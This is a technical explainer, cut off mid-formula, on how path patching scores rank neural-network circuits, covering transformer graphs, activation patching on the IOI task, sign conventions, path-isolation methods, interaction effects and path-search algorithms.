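# Ranking neural-network circuits by their contribution to a task, using path patching scores

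## Circuits, patching and the meaning of a contribution

Path patching is a technique for finding which parts of a trained neural network are responsible for a particular behavior. A researcher runs the network on two prompts that differ in a way that matters for the task, copies information from one run into the other along chosen routes, and measures how much the output changes. The researcher then ranks the routes by these scores. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner workings with the aim of turning them into algorithms that people can follow. Researchers usually use it to look for a circuit, which is a part of the network, preferably a small one, that performs one task.

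### The transformer as a computational graph

The networks studied here are transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. Circuit researchers have studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more often than any other model. It has 117 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

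At each token position the model carries a vector, the residual stream. It begins as the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Then come 12 layers. In each of them 12 attention heads read the stream and add something to it, and after them an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network) does the same. An attention head moves information between positions: its queries and keys settle how much weight each position gets, and its values settle what the head copies from there. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Since each part only ever adds, the stream is a running sum:

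$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream on entry to layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer, and $m_i$ is the output of its MLP. After the last layer, a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix turn the stream at the final position into logits.

The running sum makes it easy to draw the model as a computational graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat the attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and draw an edge wherever one node's output goes into another's input. Whatever a node adds stays in the residual stream, so each node has an edge to every node further along. They count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Treating each head's queries, keys and values as three separate inputs gives exactly this total, with 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits.

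A path is a chain of edges, and a full path runs from the input to the logits. There are far more paths than edges. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP layer or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, full paths across the 12 layers, which is too many to score one at a time. Treating queries, keys and values separately would make the number even larger.

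*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced path patching, defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. Wang and colleagues treat a head at each token position as a separate node, and other studies use single neurons as nodes.

### A task, a counterfactual and a metric

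The most common task in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference is 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. But its mean probability for the right name is only 49%. Most of the rest goes to tokens other than the two names, which the logit difference ignores. The metric also doesn't change when part of the model raises the logits of "Mary" and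 "John" equally because a name is due.

Each original input also needs a counterfactual input, which keeps the sentence structure but removes the information that the task depends on. Wang and colleagues replace the names with three unrelated random ones, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to", so that the sentence is still grammatical but no longer has a right answer.

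Using a different counterfactual changes what a score means. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) replace only the second "John" with a third name and leave "Mary and John" unchanged, as do Hanna and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so everything the model computes before the replaced word is identical on both inputs. Computations at those earlier positions therefore score exactly zero, however much the answer depends on them. Mueller and colleagues hold that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. This seems right, so two rankings for "the IOI task" using different counterfactuals can disagree without either being wrong.

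### Activation patching

With a pair of inputs and a metric in hand, the basic experiment on a node has four steps.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store the node's output.
2. Run the model on the original input and note the logit difference.
3. Run the model on the original input again, but overwrite the node's output with the stored one. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered stream.
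4. Note the new logit difference and compare it with the one from step 2.

One pair is weak evidence, so researchers average over many. In a hypothetical example, if the average logit difference falls from 3.56 to 2.06, the task information in that node contributed 1.5 points.

The same method works on a single edge. Because a node's input is a sum of earlier outputs, one can replace one term in that sum and leave the same output unchanged everywhere else it is used. Path patching extends this to longer routes. Testing every edge exactly takes a lot of computing time, with 32,491 patched runs for each pair of prompts in GPT-2 small.

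Testing parts one at a time can miss redundant parts. Wang and colleagues describe a toy model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. If one is patched, the other still produces the answer, so both score zero, although the model would fail without the pair. The reverse experiment, which copies original values into a run on the counterfactual input, would detect each of them, but it misses parts that only work together. A part's contribution, as patching measures it, is what the model loses when only that part is changed.

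### What to put in the node's place

Researchers have replaced a node's output with several things besides its value from a counterfactual run. The crudest method is zero ablation, which sets the output to 0. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They suggest that later nodes may rely on the node's average output as a constant, so setting it to 0 removes more than the information of interest. Hanna and colleagues repeat a related warning that zeros can push a model outside its normal range of activations and break it even when the node is unimportant.

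Mean ablation replaces a node's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters a good deal. In IOI sentences, a name always occurs twice. An average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which is needed to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore average over sentences with three unrelated names. They also average within each sentence template separately, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

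Counterfactual replacement takes the value from a single matched prompt. This is attractive because the node only takes values it would have on some input, and the two prompts differ only in the task information. Hanna and colleagues expect mean ablation to give similar results, but on a benchmark, Mueller and colleagues got better circuits from counterfactual values than from means. They acknowledge that this was to be expected, because they also used counterfactual values to test the circuits.

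Strictly, "activation patching" means replacing an activation with a value from a counterfactual input. Some authors also use the term for replacing an activation with zero or a mean, or for adding noise to it.

### Direct and indirect effects

The idea of crediting an effect to an intermediate variable comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying cause and effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Their opening example, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 2001 discussion, is a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. The aspirin also acts on the disease, so part of the drug's effect is direct and part passes through the aspirin, the mediator.

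In a language model the changed prompt plays the drug and a head or neuron plays the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model in the worked example gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio jumps to 13.1. Vig and colleagues express the total effect as a proportional increase, about 92.6. They then split it:

- For the natural direct effect, they change the prompt to "man" but hold the mediator at the value it had for "nurse".
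- For the natural indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the prompt and set only the mediator to the value it has for "man".

"Natural indirect effect" is an older name for activation patching, and researchers used it almost immediately to rank attention heads. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Vig and colleagues selected heads by their effect and found that patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them together. Most of the other heads had little effect, and many reduced the combined effect.

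"Direct" and "indirect" change meaning in later work, which is easy to miss. Vig and colleagues study how the *input* affects the answer, and they call any effect that passes through the node under study indirect. Wang and colleagues study how the *node* affects the logits. They call its effect direct if it reaches the logits without passing through another attention head, even if it passes through MLP layers, and indirect if a later head carries it.

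Activation patching measures the combined effect of these routes, because everything after the patched node is recomputed. For example, a head might add one point to the logit difference directly and subtract one point through a later head. If the two effects are additive, activation patching gives the head a score of zero, and it drops out of the ranking despite having two substantial effects. Path patching is designed to measure such routes separately.

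### The sign of a score

The contribution score of a node, edge or path is the task metric on the original run minus the metric after patching:

$$\text{score} = M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{patched}}$$

A part's score is positive if patching it lowers the logit difference, which means the part was helping to produce the right answer, and negative if patching it raises the difference, which means it was working against that answer.

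Published charts often use the opposite sign convention. Wang and colleagues plot the change in logit difference that a patch causes, so the most helpful heads have the largest negative values. Their use of "negative" can mislead, because in one passage the heads with a "significant negative effect" on the logit difference are helpful ones that lower it when patched, while elsewhere the "Negative" heads are harmful. Vig and colleagues also measure the change from the original run to the patched run, so a positive effect means that the metric rose. Hanna and colleagues multiply the metric by −1 to get a loss and record how much the loss increases, so helpful parts have positive scores. Anyone comparing rankings across papers has to check the sign convention first, because a flipped sign reverses the ranking.

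A negative score also does not mean that a part is defective, because the score reflects only one metric on one set of prompts. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads that push against the right name may hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong. If so, a part can hurt performance on IOI and still be useful to the model overall.

### Most helpful or most influential?

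Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the search for a circuit as a pipeline with two stages, scoring all the parts and then selecting some of them to form the circuit. They note that most earlier work focused on improving the scores and used simple rules for the selection.

The selection rule determines how negative scores are treated. Suppose four edges have scores of +2.0, +0.9, +0.2 and −1.5, and the circuit has room for two. A signed ranking selects the most helpful pair, +2.0 and +0.9, while an absolute ranking selects the most influential pair, +2.0 and −1.5. The signed ranking leaves the harmful edge outside the circuit, where patching suppresses its effect, so the circuit may well do better at the task than the whole model. Hanna and colleagues concede that signed selection would give better-performing circuits, but they rank by absolute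 score to avoid leaving out parts that matter because they harm performance.

Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking by absolute score can let in too many harmful edges, which makes the circuit a worse copy of the model, even though absolute ranking is meant to make it a closer one. Mueller and colleagues think it is legitimate to look either for what drives a behaviour, which suits signed scores, or for the model's full algorithm, including its mistakes, which suits absolute scores. They object that many studies mix the two aims by choosing parts for any strong effect and then judging the circuit by how well it performs, or by doing the reverse.

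## How path patching scores a path

To measure one route separately, path patching has to change a node's output along that route and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Researchers do this in several ways, and their scores do not all cover the same routes.

### Four runs for one connection

In the original version, by Wang and colleagues, the researcher picks a sender and a receiver. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the residual stream after the last layer, from which the model computes its logits. The researcher then measures how much the answer depends on what passes from the sender to the receiver without going through any other head. This takes four forward passes (runs of the model from input to output).

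1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the original input and store its activations.
3. Run the original input again with every head frozen at its value from pass 2, except the sender, which gets its value from pass 1. Let the MLP layers and normalisation steps compute as usual. Save the value that would arrive at the receiver.
4. Run the original input one last time with no frozen heads, and overwrite the receiver with the saved value. Everything after the receiver recomputes.

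The contribution score is the logit difference in pass 2 minus the logit difference in pass 4. Wang and colleagues average it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Pass 3 freezes the heads between the sender and the receiver so that the change in the sender's output cannot reach the receiver through them. For example, if the sender is in layer 7 and the receiver is in layer 9, counting from 0, recomputing the layer 8 heads would change their outputs and therefore the receiver's input. Pass 4 restores the sender's original output, so the change enters the model only at the receiver. When the receiver is the end of the residual stream, only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow it, so pass 3 already gives the patched logits.

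When there are several receivers, the researcher saves a value for each and then overwrites them all in one final pass. A later receiver keeps its saved value even if an earlier one has changed, so the score leaves out any influence the receivers have on one another. Wang and colleagues knew about this and went back to plain activation patching when they studied a group of heads that affect each other.

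Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) describe in *APP* how researchers usually work back through a model with this method. They first take the logits as the receiver and test every head as a sender. The heads with an effect become the next receivers, and the researchers test earlier heads against those. Scoring GPT-2 small's 144 heads against the logits on 200 pairs takes 28,800 runs of pass 3. A receiver in layer 9 adds 43,200 runs, because it has 108 possible senders and each needs passes 3 and 4 for every pair. Andersen and colleagues reduce the number of runs by discarding unpromising heads before they start.

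### Routes that the score leaves mixed together

Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute because they wanted to know how heads influence other heads and counted the MLP layers as part of the connection. This choice suits that purpose because a head may write something that a later head can only use after an MLP layer has transformed it, and with frozen MLP layers that head would score zero. The MLP layers do matter for the IOI task. Knocking out any one MLP layer after the first left GPT-2 small performing well, but knocking out all of them made it unable to do the task.

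One score covers several routes, because a path can go through or around each MLP layer between its two ends. There are two MLP layers between a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 9, which makes four routes. There are eight routes from a head in layer 9 to the logits, and 4,096 from a head in layer 0. If a head helps directly and hurts through an MLP layer, the score shows only the net effect.

The score also combines the routes into the sender and out of the receiver, because the sender's value from pass 1 reflects everything before it on the counterfactual input, and the model recomputes everything after the receiver. The score therefore covers every full path that passes through the sender and reaches the receiver without another head in between.

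Freezing the MLP layers as well would narrow the measurement to one edge of the computational graph. For a single edge, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the contribution score defined earlier. But even scoring one edge does not isolate one path, because an edge from a head in layer 5 to a head in layer 6 of GPT-2 small lies on about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ full paths.

### Giving each path its own input

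To patch one full path, a researcher has to change the input for that path but not for the others, even though all the paths start at the same tokens. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) do this by copying calculations. Wherever two later parts of the model use the same intermediate result, they give each part its own copy of the whole calculation behind that result, back to the input. They call the operation "Treeify" because it turns the graph into a tree, which has exactly one copy of the input for each full path.

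Their running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and connections that skip around both:

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input $x$ occurs four times in this formula, once for each full path. Giving each occurrence its own name yields the copied version:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

The result is the ordinary output when all four places have the original input. Replacing the original input with the counterfactual input in one place gives the output after patching one path.

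Filling in some simple functions makes this concrete. Let $f_0(x) = 2x$, and let $f_1(u) = -\max(0, u - 1)$, which does nothing until its input exceeds 1 and then subtracts the excess. The original input is 1, the counterfactual input is 0, and the output $y$ itself is the task metric. On the original input $f_0$ gives 2, so $f_1$ receives 3 and gives −2, and the output is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. On the counterfactual input everything is 0. Patching the paths one at a time gives these scores:

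| Path patched | Calculation | Output | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: x → y | 0 + 2 − 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Through f0: x → f0 → y | 1 + 0 − 2 | −1 | +2 |
| Through f1: x → f1 → y | 1 + 2 − 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Through both: x → f0 → f1 → y | 1 + 2 − 0 | 3 | −2 |

Patching the whole node $f_0$ drops its output from 2 to 0 everywhere, so $f_1$ receives 1 and gives 0. The total is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, the same as before, so the node's score is zero. Someone ranking nodes by this score would put $f_0$ at the bottom, although it lies on both the most helpful path in the network and the most harmful one.

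In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) build a toy network with the same feature. One of its input neurons pushes the output down directly and up by an equal amount through a second neuron. At some inputs, the first neuron is active but contributes nothing on net. The researchers conclude that excitation and inhibition are properties of paths rather than of single units, which seems right for any network with this kind of branching.

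### The proportion explained

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed their method to test sets of paths. The researcher proposes a hypothesis $H$, which is a list of paths that are supposed to be important. Those paths get the original input $x$ and all others get the counterfactual input $x'$. Call the result $G_H(x, x')$, and call the model's ordinary output $G(x)$. If the hypothesis is right, the two should be about equal. The average unexplained effect measures how far apart they are:

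$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x),\, G_H(x, x')\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs of inputs, and $\delta$ is any measure of how much two outputs differ. It can be the absolute difference between two numbers, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average total effect is the same quantity with the counterfactual input on every path:

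$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x),\, G(x')\big)\big]$$

Dividing one by the other puts hypotheses on a common scale:

$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A hypothesis that lists every path scores 100%, and one that lists no paths scores 0%. Scores can also be negative. In the four-path example, the total effect is 1. The hypothesis that every path matters except the one through both layers leaves an unexplained effect of 2, so it scores −100%. The hypothesis that neither path through $f_0$ matters scores 100%, because the effects of those two paths cancel.

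A high proportion can also come from a very large denominator. Suppose the metric is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the true next token a high probability. If the model is usually right and confident, feeding it an unrelated input makes the loss very large, so even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with the loss of a uniform guess in such cases. They also note that the measure only tests whether a set of paths is sufficient. If the output follows the majority of several identical components, any set that includes most of them accounts for the full effect, and the remaining components look unimportant.

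All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. Drawing a different one for each path would create states that never occur when the network runs normally. Suppose three components compute the same thing and the next node takes their average. If they share a counterfactual input, the node receives the average it would get on that input, whereas three different inputs would give it an average of three unrelated values. Sharing the input also reduces computation, since the software can compute a repeated term once and reuse it.

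### When the sign matters

An absolute difference is fine for asking whether a hypothesis is complete, but it is no use for finding out whether a path helps or hurts. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues want to explain a particular output, they keep one original input fixed, sample many counterfactual inputs, and average the change in the loss $L$ without taking its absolute value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L\big(G_H(x, x')\big) - L\big(G(x)\big)\big]$$

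If the change in loss from patching is positive, the patched paths were helping the model. If it is negative, the model does better without their information. In one example, a text mentions the Newport Folk festival and later reaches the word "Newport" again, where the true next word is "Jazz". Patching lowers the loss there because the patched paths had been pushing the model to repeat "Folk".

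When averaging over many prompts, one can take the absolute value for each prompt and then average, as the AUE does, or average first. If a path adds 1 to the metric on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, the first method gives 1 and the second gives 0. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a case where averaging first is useful, in which half the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger and half ask which is smaller. A part of the model that just favours the more common word will help on some prompts and hurt on the versions that ask the opposite question, so averaging first removes its effect from the results. But this cancellation can also hide real errors, and for testing hypotheses Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures that do not allow it.

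Signed rankings nearly always average a path's scores across prompts, so positive and negative effects can cancel. A path with an average score near zero may do nothing, or it may have opposite effects on different prompts. Reporting the average absolute effect beside the signed average would distinguish these cases.

### Following a message along one path

Copying every shared calculation is a clear way to define the intervention and a clumsy way to carry it out. Isolating Path Effects (IPE), a method from Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, gets the score for one path by following a single change from node to node. Take a path through nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the logits. Let $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ be what these nodes receive on the original run, and $x'_a$ what the first one receives on the counterfactual run. The change in the message that each node sends is:

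$$\Delta m_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a)$$

$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

$$\Delta m_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

At each step, the node's input differs from the original only in the output of its predecessor on the path. Path patching then sends the node's new output only to the next node on the path, whereas ordinary edge patching would let it spread to everything downstream. The last change goes into the final residual stream, from which the logits are computed.

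On the path through both layers of the four-path example, the input changes by 0 − 1 = −1, which changes the output of $f_0$ by −2. The input of $f_1$ then falls from 3 to 1, so its output rises by 2, from −2 to 0. Adding 2 to the original output of 1 gives 3, and the score is −2, as in the table. The two methods agree on any single path because both keep everything off the path at its original value. IPE takes much less compute, since it runs only the nodes on the path.

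Brunello and colleagues also have an ablation version, which removes the first node's message instead of replacing it, so that $\Delta m_a = -f_a(x_a)$. They score it by how far the logit of the correct token falls, as a percentage of its original size. They call this a logit difference, but unlike the logit difference of the IOI studies it involves only one token. With counterfactual inputs they use a different metric, the indirect effect, which compares two probabilities:

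$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(t') - P(t')}{P(t')} + \frac{P(t) - P^*(t)}{P^*(t)}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the original answer, $t'$ is the answer that fits the counterfactual input, $P$ is a probability before patching, and $P^*$ is the same probability after patching. If patching halves the probability of $t$ and doubles the probability of $t'$, the score is 1. The score uses relative changes, so a shift from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.3 to 0.6.

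Sender–receiver patching and edge patching patch sets of paths that share certain edges, but the copied-input construction patches exactly one path when one copy gets the counterfactual input. Brunello and colleagues write that existing path patching methods patch sets of paths rather than single ones, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an overview of the competition in which they entered IPE, repeats this claim. However, Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier copied-input work matches their own definition of a path's contribution. IPE adds a calculation that takes little compute and an automatic search.

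The calculation was not entirely new either. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) had used nearly the same one to avoid the cost of copying. Their main method, observable propagation, uses a model's weights to find directions in its activations that matter for a task, such as choosing between "she" and "he". They needed path patching to decide which paths to look at. For each component along a path, they take its original input, subtract the previous component's original output and add that component's altered output:

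$$x^{(i)}_{\text{altered}} = x^{(i)}_{\text{original}} - o^{(i-1)}_{\text{original}} + o^{(i-1)}_{\text{altered}}$$

This is the IPE step in different notation. However, their paths can start at any head or MLP layer, whereas IPE's finished paths all start at the token embeddings. The first component in their paths takes its output from the counterfactual run, so a path's score covers every route from the tokens to that component.

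Dunefsky and Cohan also subtract in the opposite order, taking the patched output minus the original one. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, a language model with 24 layers, head 14 of layer 17 has a score of 5.004 on the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Under the convention used here, that would be −5.004. If the original prompt has a man's name and the counterfactual has a woman's, as in their description of the method, a head that handles gender correctly should have a negative score here, because it should lower the logit of "she" and patching it should raise the metric. Measuring "he" minus "she" would reverse the sign again.

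### Why the scores need not add up

The four scores in the worked example are +1, +2, −1 and −2, which sum to 0. But replacing the whole input lowers the output from 1 to 0, a total effect of 1.

The discrepancy comes from $f_1$, where two of the paths meet. Patched separately, these paths score −1 and −2, which sum to −3. But patching both at once changes the input of $f_1$ from 3 to 0 and its output from −2 to 0, so their joint score is −2. Lowering the input from 1 to 0 has no effect because $f_1$ is flat there.

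We cannot recover the total effect from the separate path scores. For example, replacing $f_1$ with the straight line $f_1(u) = -u$ leaves all four path scores unchanged but makes the output 0 for every input, so the total effect becomes 0.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general rule. The effect of patching a set of components together is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more:

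$$\text{joint effect} = \sum_{i} \text{effect}(i) + \sum_{|T| \ge 2} \text{interaction}(T)$$

They prove this for components of a model, and the same algebra works for the four copies of the input. Four paths have 11 possible interaction terms. In the example, ten are zero, and the eleventh, for the two paths into $f_1$, is +1, which is the missing amount.

Interactions vanish if everything after the patched parts is linear apart from a constant, and they tend to be small if the original and counterfactual activations are close. In a real transformer they can be large. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, the logit difference fell by 3.68. Patching only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit made it fall further, which could not be predicted from separate scores, each measured against an otherwise intact model.

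A path patching score measures a path's effect when every other path is in its original state. Liu and colleagues point out that this is one of $2^{k-1}$ possible situations for each of $k$ paths, since every other path could be patched or not. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, is a weighted average of the path's scores across all these situations. In the four-path example, the path from the input straight to $f_1$ scores −1 if the other path into $f_1$ is intact and 0 if it is patched, which averages to −0.5. The path through both layers scores −2 or −1, which averages to −1.5. The other two paths score +1 and +2 in every situation, so the four Shapley values do sum to 1.

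Computing Shapley values for a real model is out of the question, so Liu and colleagues propose a substitute that also sums to the total effect. They move the input gradually from the counterfactual to the original, multiply the slopes along the path at each point, and add up the results:

$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\,\frac{\partial A_0}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

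Here $A_0$ is the input, $A_1$ to $A_L$ are the activations of the successive neurons on the path, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the counterfactual input to 1 at the original. In their own toy network, this agrees with the Shapley values. In the four-path example, it gives +1, +2, −0.67 and −1.33, which sum to 1 but don't quite match the Shapley values, because the two paths through $f_1$ get slightly different shares.

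Path patching scores do not sum to the total, which makes them less useful for dividing up an output. But each score has a plain experimental meaning, since it measures what happens when only that path carries the other input's information. The choice of method makes little difference to the ranking in this small example, where all three methods put the four paths in the same signed order. When the paths are ranked by absolute score, however, the two that path patching scores at +2 and −2 tie for first place, while the other two methods put the helpful path ahead of the harmful one.

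### Too many paths to score

Scoring every path would take too long even in a small model. GPT-2 small has 26¹² (about 9.5 × 10¹⁶) full paths, and scoring them all for a single pair of prompts would take about 3,000 years at a million paths per second. Treating queries, keys and values as separate ways into a head raises the options per layer from 26 to 74 and the number of paths to about 2.7 × 10²². Neither count includes token positions. An attention head can carry information from any earlier token to a later one, so counting each choice of positions as a separate path would multiply the total many times over.

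Nearly all of these paths are long, and a typical one passes through about 17 heads and MLP layers. Only 515,387 paths pass through three or fewer, which is few enough to score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite earlier work which found that in networks with skip connections, a small number of fairly short paths often accounts for most of the effect. Brunello and colleagues likewise rely on the observation that longer paths tend to have less influence. But this describes typical paths, and 10¹⁷ small effects could still add up to a non-negligible total.

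IPE's search starts at the logits and works backward. It scores each node that feeds directly into the logits as a partial path. If the score reaches a threshold, the algorithm extends the path with each possible predecessor and scores each new path. If the score is below the threshold, the algorithm drops the path, along with every longer path that ends with it. A path is complete when it reaches the token embeddings. When a benchmark requires scores for edges, Brunello and colleagues give each edge the sum of the scores of all the complete paths that use it.

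Working forward from the tokens would let the algorithm reuse each partial result, but it would also require scoring unfinished paths, which have no single effect on the logits. The message from an unfinished path could continue along any of the routes ahead, so an exact score would need a run of the whole remaining model. Brunello and colleagues tried estimating the effect with gradients, but the estimates were poor in the early layers, where a forward search would first rely on them.

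The backward search depends on the assumption that a full path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a case where this fails. If $f_0(x)$ is roughly $-x$, then $f_0$ erases the input from the stream, and a later node $f_1$ receives about zero whatever the input is. The partial path from $f_1$ to the output scores nothing and the search stops there, although each of the two full paths through $f_1$ can have a large effect when patched alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would count such a pair as unimportant on these inputs, which is reasonable for a compact circuit. But a ranking of individual paths would miss both, even though path patching is good at separating such opposed paths.

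The threshold also applies to the signed score, so the search keeps only helpful paths. With a threshold of 0.5 in the four-path example, it would reject $f_1$ at the first step and never test either path through it. Brunello and colleagues found that the number of paths, and with it the amount of computation, grows exponentially as the threshold falls, which makes the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

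Dunefsky and Cohan control the cost by fixing the number of paths instead. They find the $k$ most important single edges, extend each one backward, keep the best $k$ of the longer paths, and repeat. The time this takes is proportional to

$$n k (p m + m \log m)$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds, $m$ the number of nodes and $p$ the cost of scoring one path. With ten paths, 12 rounds and the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, it comes to fewer than 19,000 path scores. The budget is predictable, but this method can also miss an important path whose last few steps look weak.

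Liu and colleagues avoid that problem for their own gradient-based score. Their search calculates an upper limit on the absolute score of all paths that share a given beginning, and always extends the beginning with the highest limit. It accepts a finished path only when the path's exact absolute score is at least as large as every limit still in the queue. The search therefore returns the paths with the largest absolute scores, without assuming that contributions shrink along the way. On a laptop, it handled a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths, and the running time grew in proportion to the number of paths requested. That network was a plain stack of MLP layers for images, with no attention heads, and the search has no guaranteed worst-case running time.

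## From scores to a ranking of circuits

To turn a list of scores into a circuit, a researcher has to decide what to rank and where to cut off the list, even if the scores are exact.

### Edges, paths and whole subgraphs

An edge score covers every full path that uses one edge, and a path score covers a single route from the input to the logits. Researchers can also score a whole subgraph at once by patching everything outside it, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do for sets of paths. For circuits made of edges, Hanna and colleagues set the input of each node $v$ in such a run to

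$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \big)$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The value $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on the counterfactual input. The value $z_u$ is its output in the current run, which can differ from the ordinary one because $u$ may have received some counterfactual values too.

A subgraph's score includes all the interactions inside it, so it shows whether its parts can do the task together. But there are too many subgraphs to score them all. The four-path network of the previous section has only 16 sets of paths, while GPT-2 small has $2^{32{,}491}$ sets of edges, a number with 9,781 digits. Researchers therefore rank parts, build a few circuits from the top of the list, and score only those circuits as wholes.

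It also matters whether the parts are paths or edges. Suppose a researcher selects the paths a → m → c and b → m → d. Their edges also form a → m → d and b → m → c, so a circuit defined by its edges contains all four paths, including two that the researcher didn't select and that may be harmful.

### Adding path scores up into edge scores

To enter a benchmark that ranks edges, Brunello and colleagues sum IPE's path scores over all the complete paths through each edge. In the four-path network, with path scores of +1 (direct), +2 (through $f_0$), −1 (through $f_1$) and −2 (through both), the sums come out as follows:

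| Edge | Sum of path scores | Score from patching the edge itself |
|---|---|---|
| x → y | +1 | +1 |
| x → f0 | 0 | 0 |
| f0 → y | +2 | +2 |
| x → f1 | −1 | −1 |
| f0 → f1 | −2 | −2 |
| f1 → y | −3 | −2 |

The last row differs because two paths meet in $f_1$, and patching both changes the output by less than the sum of their separate scores. Summing scores assumes that the effects of paths are additive. In a transformer, a single edge can lie on trillions of paths, so this kind of error can arise in many more places.

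Opposed paths also cancel in the sum, so the edge from x to $f_0$ gets zero, as the node $f_0$ did. If the search keeps only helpful paths, as IPE's published algorithm does, the edge gets +2 instead, but the edge scores then describe only part of what the model does.

A path with ten edges adds its full score to the total of each edge, so an edge can reach a high total through one strong path or many weak ones. Brunello and colleagues intend edges on several paths to score higher, which is reasonable if the aim is to find connections that many paths use. However, the total no longer measures the effect of any particular experiment.

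### Chains that recur across circuits

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) rank paths differently in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*. They first find circuits for thousands of prompts, then look for chains of components that recur. In a later version, *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these chains skill paths. The method has three steps.

1. Split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 components whose outputs add up to the layer's output.
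2. Find circuits by removing edges that the prediction doesn't need.
3. Repeat this for two altered versions of each prompt, and keep the chains that are in the original prompt's circuit but in neither of the others.

The first step has to deal with MLP layers, which respond to the sum of their inputs and not to each input separately. Chen and colleagues write

$$\text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x) + x) = \text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x)) + \text{mlp}(x) + \text{Cps}(x)$$

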